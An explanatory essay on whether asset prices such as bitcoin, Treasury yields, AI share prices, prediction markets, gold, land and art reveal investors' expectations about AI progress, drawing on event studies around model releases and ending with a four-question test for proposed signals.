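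Thursday's fall was at least a response to real news. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein went further and called bitcoin's price a "prediction market" on whether developers will upgrade bitcoin in time. The table takes this literally, assuming that worry about cryptography explains the whole fall since 1 December and that buyers had no such worry before.

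| Time | Fall since 1 December | Chance of a break, if it would make bitcoin worthless | Chance, if it would halve the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, end of New York trading | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Friday, early evening in London | 17% | 17% | 34% |
| Saturday evening | 27% | 27% | 55% |

On this reading, the chance of a break more than doubled between Thursday and Saturday, although nobody published any evidence that an attack had become easier. The most alarming new claim was false. On Friday afternoon Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive convicted of securities fraud, posted that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. If true, this would have meant that ordinary computers could break both RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI scientist, replied that the company had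 "not achieved this result". The half-hour crash came that night. The timing doesn't prove that the rumour caused it, but the later part of the fall looks much more like the result of fear and forced selling than a response to new information.

On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI published a statement saying that their models had separately led researchers to weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to $44,700 within three minutes, then fell back to about $43,200 by mid-afternoon.

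Even if traders had been perfectly informed, a fall in bitcoin's price would have been a poor measure of AI progress, because a human mathematician who found the same weaknesses would have hurt bitcoin just as much. AI can also advance a great deal in medicine or programming without affecting elliptic-curve cryptography.

### Who can repair a loss of trust?

If a criminal forges a customer's login and moves money, the bank can identify the customer by other means, such as a branch visit, then issue a new key and correct its ledger. It may not recover money sent to another bank, but it can restore the customer's balance at its own expense. A broken signature method would be expensive for the bank, but the customer would still have a claim on somebody who can pay.

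Standards bodies can replace the mathematics. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. They rely on different problems, including one about finding short routes between points on a grid with hundreds of dimensions (a *lattice*). Anthropic and OpenAI say their secret findings don't affect these standards. Anthropic's published paper concerns lattices, but according to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged that it threatens nothing in use. NIST's standards also include a signature based only on hashes, which provides a fallback if lattices turn out to be weaker than expected.

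Organizations have to install NIST's new methods themselves. The British agency wants the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, and has kept that date. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could itself take important systems down. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants systems built so that operators can swap one algorithm for another, which would make the next change easier.

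Whitehouse says that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. That figure covers encryption, which keeps data secret, and is little evidence about signatures. Upgrading encryption is usually more urgent because a spy can record data today and read it once an attack exists. A forger can't use a future attack to steal a coin today, but could later use it to backdate a contract or a signed photograph. Anyone who relies on old signed files should therefore have an independent service time-stamp them with a post-quantum signature before an attack becomes practical.

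Bitcoin has no owner who can order a repair. On 3 December nine contributors to its main software said that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority and that they would draft proposals by the end of January 2027. They knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. After public review, users have to decide whether to adopt the change. Taproot, a much less urgent upgrade, was first proposed in January 2018 and took effect in November 2021. Fear may speed up this upgrade, but the new signatures are much larger. One of NIST's standard signatures takes up about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for Bitcoin's newest type, so each block would hold fewer payments unless users also agreed to make room.

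No person or company can change Bitcoin's rules alone, which makes the cap on supply credible but also makes repairs slow. *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* (Stone, 2026) reports that Solana and Zcash are speeding up their upgrades. A cryptocurrency with a small group of leading developers can probably repair itself faster, but its owners have to trust that group not to change the rules in ways they dislike.

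Users can also fail to agree. In 2016, after a thief took about $50 million from an investment fund on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, most users adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money. A minority refused on principle and kept the old version, whose coins still trade separately. A disputed repair of Bitcoin could likewise leave two ledgers, each with at most 21 million coins and with supporters who consider it the real Bitcoin.

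Once Bitcoin accepts new signatures, owners will still have to use their old keys to move their coins to new addresses, so coins whose keys are lost can't be moved. If 50 million addresses each needed one transaction and the network handled 500,000 a day, the move would take 100 days, even if nobody made any other payments.

Users would then have to choose what happens to coins that haven't moved. If users leave the coins alone, whoever first carries out the attack can take them, and selling them would push down the price for everyone else. Freezing the coins after a deadline, as some developers proposed in 2025, would protect the price but confiscate coins from owners who were merely slow, such as an heir who finds the key a year late. It would also show that a majority can cancel someone's coins, which is the kind of power many owners bought bitcoin to escape.

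In the meantime, VPNLab advises bitcoin owners to keep savings at an address that hides the public key and not to reuse that address after spending from it. It also warns against wallets advertised as "quantum-proof", since none can protect bitcoin until the network accepts post-quantum signatures.

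## Reading asset prices for signs of AI progress

Bitcoin is sensitive to one narrow kind of AI advance, which is an advance that weakens its signatures. Finding out whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy requires a price that depends on the whole economy. The usual candidate is the *real yield*, the interest rate on a bond after inflation. The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, or TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so anyone can look up the real yield on a given day.

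### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real yields should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon, whether they expect prosperity or human extinction, because either prospect gives people less reason to save.

Suppose someone consumes 100 this year and expects to consume 102 next year. An extra unit matters less to people who already have more. In the simplest version of the theory, it is worth about 2% less next year than now. The person is also slightly impatient and would want 1% for waiting even if next year were no richer. A loan therefore has to pay about 3% to be worth making. If there is also a 1% chance that nobody will be alive next year to collect, it has to pay about 4%. The rule is

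real interest rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

| Impatience | Expected growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 0 | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 30% | 0 | 31% |

Chow and colleagues are interested in the case in the last row. They define transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

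A long bond should reflect such a boom well before it starts. If everyone were certain of 20 more years at 2% growth and then 10 years at 30%, the 30-year real yield would be the average of the yearly interest rates, or about 12%. But if investors gave the boom only a one-in-ten chance, the yield would be about 3.3%, barely above the 3% it would be without a boom. Even a 50% chance would raise it only to about 5%. The effect is small because the bond's price is an average over both possibilities, and the bond is worth far more if there is no boom and people stay relatively poor. Ordinary yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't certain of a boom, but only weak evidence that they dismiss it.

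The rule also leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more in case things go badly. In the version with risk, a spread of 20 percentage points around expected growth lowers the interest rate by about 2 points. Wachter and Wachter infer from spending on AI that investors expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk. The simple rule would put the interest rate 5 points above its level at 2% growth, but in their model, which includes the risk, the rate rises by about half a point.

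In some cases, growth wouldn't raise interest rates at all. If people care only about having more than their neighbours, they will value extra money as much as before after a boom that enriches everyone equally. Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can have the same effect, because people may still value extra spending highly when they can buy things that didn't exist before. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An expected extinction would still raise rates in all these cases.

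Chow and colleagues checked the growth half of the argument with bond yields and professional forecasts from dozens of countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth estimate by one percentage point, the real yield rose by about half a point on average. This is the direction the theory predicts, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in yields.

The evidence on extinction is less direct, because it comes from changes in individual life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But someone who expects to die may still save for their children. Extinction would remove that reason too, so its effect on saving could be larger.

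### Why the level of yields settles little

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument in January 2023, real yields on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

Yields have since risen. In May 2026 the 30-year Treasury yield, which isn't adjusted for inflation, reached its highest level since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). The rise fits the prediction that AI would bring high interest rates, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made in a table of what investors should expect, but there were other reasons for it. PIMCO (2026), a large bond investor, found that 10-year yields rose by 51 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the three months after the Iran conflict began, and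 attributed 38 of these to changed expectations about short-term interest rates.

AI can also raise yields without changing anyone's beliefs about growth. Technology companies had borrowed $250 billion worldwide by early June, and an investor quoted by Reuters put their capital spending at $750–850 billion a year. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how this borrowing adds to the supply of long-term debt. Buyers demand a higher yield to absorb more bonds, even if they think the data centres are a bad investment.

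That effect is also limited. It is strongest when investors treat the companies' bonds as substitutes for government bonds, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Since late 2025, investors have begun to demand a larger premium over government bond yields on many of these bonds, as they do on ordinary companies' bonds. So it would be a mistake to attribute most of the rise in yields to AI, whether through borrowing or beliefs.

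### What happened to yields around 30 AI releases

An event study avoids some of these problems by comparing prices around dated news with prices at other times. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to AI. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

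Yields fell around these releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access. For example, the evaluator METR received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

A release can be a breakthrough or a disappointment, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. One of its questions asks when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including a robotics task. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the forecast moved earlier, and changed little around the others.

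Thirty releases is a small sample, and yields move constantly for other reasons. If a yield typically moves 6 basis points in a day, its net change over a window of 31 trading days would typically be about 33 basis points, more than enough to hide an effect of 10. Averaging 30 separate windows would reduce the noise to about 6 basis points, but the windows overlap. The year 2025 alone had 16 releases, so with windows of 30 trading days either side, an average day that year fell into more than three of them. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide each day's change among the overlapping releases, then test the result in three ways.

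The first test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counts how often they produce a move as large as the real dates did. It assumes that labs choose dates roughly at random within a year. The second test keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data against them by up to 199 trading days in each direction. This allows for one lab's launch prompting another's, but it has to leave out releases after 7 July 2025. The table gives the chance of a move this large if AI releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds.

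| Test | All releases, 15 days either side | All releases, 30 days either side | Forecast moved earlier, 15 days | Forecast moved earlier, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 4% | 13% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Shifted yields | 8% | 15% | 3% | 12% |

The third test does not use the calendar. It checks whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most. They did over the shorter window, and a pattern this strong would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. Over the longer window, the pattern disappears. All three tests therefore support a fall in the weeks close to a release better than a fall that lasts six weeks.

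The result held up reasonably well in further checks. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and news sentiment. They also drew their random dates from days when other news tends to arrive, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and bond auctions. The fall around the 17 releases remained statistically significant for long-term bonds. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios made the result too weak to distinguish from chance. One of the release dates, in March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

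### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

In theory, yields should rise when investors come to expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Instead, yields fell, mostly when forecasters thought AI progress was speeding up.

The most literal reading keeps the theory and concludes that AI releases made investors expect lower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. The trade magazine Risk.net took this view of an earlier version of the study in *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, on this reading, each release would have lowered investors' expectation of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

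These numbers are hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of a rich economy's normal growth rate. Alternatively, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors must have started at 2.9% or more, unless they kept raising their estimate again between releases. At 2.9% a year, an extreme outcome within 30 years is more likely than not, and few bond traders can have believed that in November 2022.

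A change in extinction risk also cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should move both prices by the same proportion, but ordinary long-term bonds gained more than TIPS. Expected inflation may have fallen as well.

**Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think Treasury yields fell because investors expect more growth. Faster growth raises tax revenue, but much government spending depends on the number of old people or on what Congress approves. Using official budget estimates, they calculate that for each dollar of revenue lost to slower growth, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. Faster growth therefore leaves more money to repay lenders.

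They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced this in, though the article gives 101 elsewhere. If the 70-point figure is right, investors would have to raise their growth expectations by just over 0.01 percentage points to explain the 9-basis-point fall reported for a typical release. A revision that small is much more plausible than the beliefs the literal reading requires.

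The calculation depends on politics, however. Under official projections, the US government spends more than it raises for the next 30 years, even before interest, so the whole present value of its debt comes from surpluses that future governments would have to run after 2055. Congress could also use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. The German development bank KfW (2026) finds in simulations that AI growth could make US debt more sustainable, but lists tax cuts among the risks. The estimates also describe ordinary growth. If AI moved income from wages to profits, which the US taxes differently, revenue might not keep up with growth.

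If investors saw US debt as safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year insurance. This is only moderate evidence against that reading, since most of the benefit would come long after those five years.

**Gains for people who save.** Faster growth need not make everyone richer. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI moves income to owners of capital, who save more of it. Their saving eventually lowers interest rates. According to a revised abstract, rates first rise while the investment boom needs funding and end up lower once the capital is in place.

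In another model, by the economist Caleb Maresca, the buyers of safe bonds don't profit from AI and may even lose their wages to it, so they want to save whatever happens to average growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result. In that model, richer households get a larger share of AI's labour, so everyone competes to build up wealth beforehand, and rates rise. Both models are reasonable, but they predict opposite changes in interest rates, so an investor can't use the theory to decide which way to bet.

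PIMCO also favours saving as an explanation, because workers who fear for their jobs may put money aside. It tracked the real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. That rate had risen by about 100 basis points since January 2023, but it fell by a combined 100 on 43 days with major AI releases. About half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a smaller *term premium*, the extra yield investors want for locking money up. Either worried savers or safer government debt could shrink that premium.

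If shareholders were gaining from these releases, share prices should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear move in the S&P 500 or in the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Share prices are volatile enough that a real gain could go undetected, but the data contain no direct evidence of one.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases, up to August 2025.

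Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points over the 15 trading days either side of a closed AI model's release, and rose by 11 to 15 around open releases. These changes roughly cancel out, so Björkegren found no clear effect across all 47 releases. The evidence for the fall is stronger, because in some tests the rise around open releases couldn't be distinguished from the general trend.

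This is a problem for the view that yields measure the speed of AI progress, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. The pattern could instead reflect who benefits. A closed model mostly enriches its maker and the maker's shareholders, while an open one lets many firms build their own systems, and those firms may need to borrow, which would raise interest rates.

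Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the AI forecast forward and those that pushed it back, although this split is central to Andrews and Farboodi's paper. The two papers use different samples, and Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which make open models. But two careful studies of the same bonds disagree about which releases matter, so the pattern may partly be luck.

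The Metaculus split has its own weakness. The forecast on a second Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "faster" releases, but it also rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. So the "slower" releases were mildly good news on average, which may be why yields didn't rise in response. The evidence for this is weak, because the forecast rose around only three of the 13 and stayed the same around most of the others.

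Yields probably fell around major closed-model releases between 2022 and 2025. The fiscal and saving explanations require investors to hold less extreme beliefs than the literal one does, but other prices don't clearly support any of the three. Until somebody can tell them apart, a fall in yields could mean that investors expect faster growth, slower growth or a less equal division of the gains.

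### Share prices and AI launches

The direction in which share prices would move is ambiguous too. A simple formula values a share at next year's dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and dividend growth, and faster economic growth raises both of those rates. Under the simple rule for interest rates, with 1% impatience, the gap stays at 1 point whether growth is 2% or 5%, so share prices don't move. But if the value of extra consumption falls 2% for each 1% that people get richer, growth counts double in the interest rate. The same rise in growth then lifts the interest rate from 5% to 11% and widens the gap from 3 points to 6, which halves share prices.

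Chow and colleagues add that AI firms would be worthless after an extinction, that a government might seize the profits of a transformative system, and that the firm that builds it might not be publicly traded.

The prediction is clearer for shares in firms that AI might replace. According to the table in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, substitutes for advanced AI should lose value while AI assets and complements gain it. Goldman reports for CNN in *No, but seriously* that software shares plunged in early 2026 after Anthropic's Claude became able to perform tasks for law firms. The fall fits this prediction, but it is evidence about those firms' future profits, not about how fast AI is advancing in general. A mediocre product sold at a very low price could hurt an incumbent as badly as a brilliant one. Investors were also nervous then about a possible American attack on Iran and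 new tariffs.

A comparison would help separate these causes. Suppose that in the week of a launch, legal software shares fall 9%, other software shares 5% and the whole market 1%. Only the 4-point gap between legal and other software is specific to legal software. The 4-point gap between other software and the market might reflect a wider fear about AI or ordinary bad news for software, such as weak sales.

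An advance in AI can make an AI company's share price fall. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day. R1 was an advance, but it made investors question how much companies would need to spend on AI chips. Anyone using Nvidia's share price to measure progress would have concluded that AI had suffered a setback. They would also have been a week late, since anyone could download the model from the day of its release.

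Investors may buy AI shares as insurance against AI making them poorer, so high prices for these shares may not mean that investors expect AI to succeed. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this behavior. In the model, each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", in which total consumption jumps by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. With the degree of risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household.

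In that event, AI firms' dividends rise to about 3.2 times their old level, while other firms' dividends rise 20%. AI shares pay out most when the household most needs money, so it will pay a high price for them even if it thinks the event is unlikely. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly twice that of other shares. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, because no one would be alive to receive the dividends.

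On this account, a boom in AI shares could reflect fear among people who can't buy stakes in private AI firms. That fear might also raise the price of safe bonds, and Andrews and Farboodi mention this as another possible reason yields fell.

AI agents wrote everything except the preface, in which Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, says that one of the paper's formal results is wrong as stated. That result concerns when households would block AI development, so the error doesn't undermine the pricing argument. A bigger problem is that the paper never tests whether investors buy AI shares for the reason it proposes. It only notes that AI shares are expensive, which they would also be if buyers were just optimistic.

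### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 60%. This looks like the most direct signal, because each contract is tied to a specific event.

Björkegren gives the example of Polymarket, where traders could bet on when OpenAI would release GPT-5. The price began to climb on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. Somebody may have known the date or read the hints well. But a release date is poor evidence of how good a model will be, because a lab can release a weak one early.

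Contracts on larger questions have other problems. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AI has doubled the rate of economic growth by then. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the site pays no interest, they will offer only about 58 cents today, even if they are certain to win. A contract on human extinction can't pay its winners. If few people trade a contract, one person with a few thousand dollars can move the price.

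Metaculus avoids the interest problem because its forecasters don't stake money, but they also lose no money by being slow or careless. Its forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95% since late 2023, so good news can barely raise it. More informative questions, such as when the world economy will first grow by 30% in a year, had at most a few hundred forecasters in June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for the question that Andrews and Farboodi used.

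### Land, gold and art

If AI can make almost anything except land, gold and old paintings, investors might start buying these before the change arrives. Only the prices of these assets can show that investors as a group want more of them, and those prices are hard to interpret. Commentators often look for a "flow" of money into the assets, but the amount traded doesn't show increased demand, because every purchase is also a sale.

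Land could become very valuable if AI replaced workers but still needed somewhere to put factories and data centres. Chow and colleagues point out that this depends on whether production can do without more land, which nobody knows. Land prices also respond strongly to interest rates. A plot that earns a steady rent of 3,000 a year is worth 60,000 at an interest rate of 5% and 75,000 at 4%, so its price can rise by a quarter without any change in expected scarcity. Land prices are therefore hard to interpret for the same reasons as bond yields, and planning decisions and local jobs add further noise.

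Gold trades constantly, so its price is at least up to date, but some of its largest buyers have motives unrelated to AI. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, more than a quarter of what mines produced. Many wanted reserves that a foreign government couldn't freeze, after Western countries froze Russia's in 2022. Goldman attributes the record price of over $5,500 an ounce in early 2026 to fear, mostly about geopolitics. By early December gold had fallen by about a third while AI had advanced enormously, so its price is a very poor measure of AI progress.

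Art prices are hard to read for signs of AI progress because most paintings come up for sale only once in decades. A price index has to compare different works, so it may rise only because better paintings came to auction that year. The biggest sales follow a fixed calendar, so there are often no prices from the weeks around an AI release. Fashion can also hide any effect of AI, as when an artist's prices double after a museum show.

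### A test for any proposed signal

Before treating a price as a sign of AI progress, an investor can ask four things:

1. Did somebody state beforehand which way the price should move?
2. Did it move before the news was public?
3. Did anyone allow for other news in the same period?
4. Is there a similar asset that AI should not have affected, and did it behave differently?

Without the first condition, any price movement can count as a success, because someone can always invent a reason for it afterwards. The second condition matters because a price that moves only after an announcement adds little information to the announcement. For example, Bitcoin's fall in December 2026 began after the government's warning.

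| Proposed signal | Direction stated beforehand | Moved before public news | Other news allowed for | Comparison asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond yields around AI releases | Yes, but they moved the other way | Yes, by two to three weeks | Yes, fairly thoroughly | Weak, since AI should affect nearly all bonds |
| Software shares, early 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Not shown | No | None reported |
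| Contract on GPT-5's release | Yes, by its terms | Yes, by four days | Little need | Little need |
| Gold, early 2026 | No | Not shown | No | Bitcoin, which fell for reasons of its own |

Only the GPT-5 contract does well, and it is about the least interesting question. The bond evidence is more thorough, but economists explained the fall only after they had seen it.

The bond studies stop at the end of 2025, so later releases can still test them fairly. Researchers could write down now that yields should fall around closed releases and rise around open ones, then check the releases of 2026 and 2027. Foreign bonds would help explain any fall around closed releases. If American yields fall while yields in a country with little debt, such as Switzerland, stay the same, that would favour the idea that AI makes US debt safer. If yields fall everywhere, extra saving becomes the better explanation,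 since savers can buy bonds in any country.
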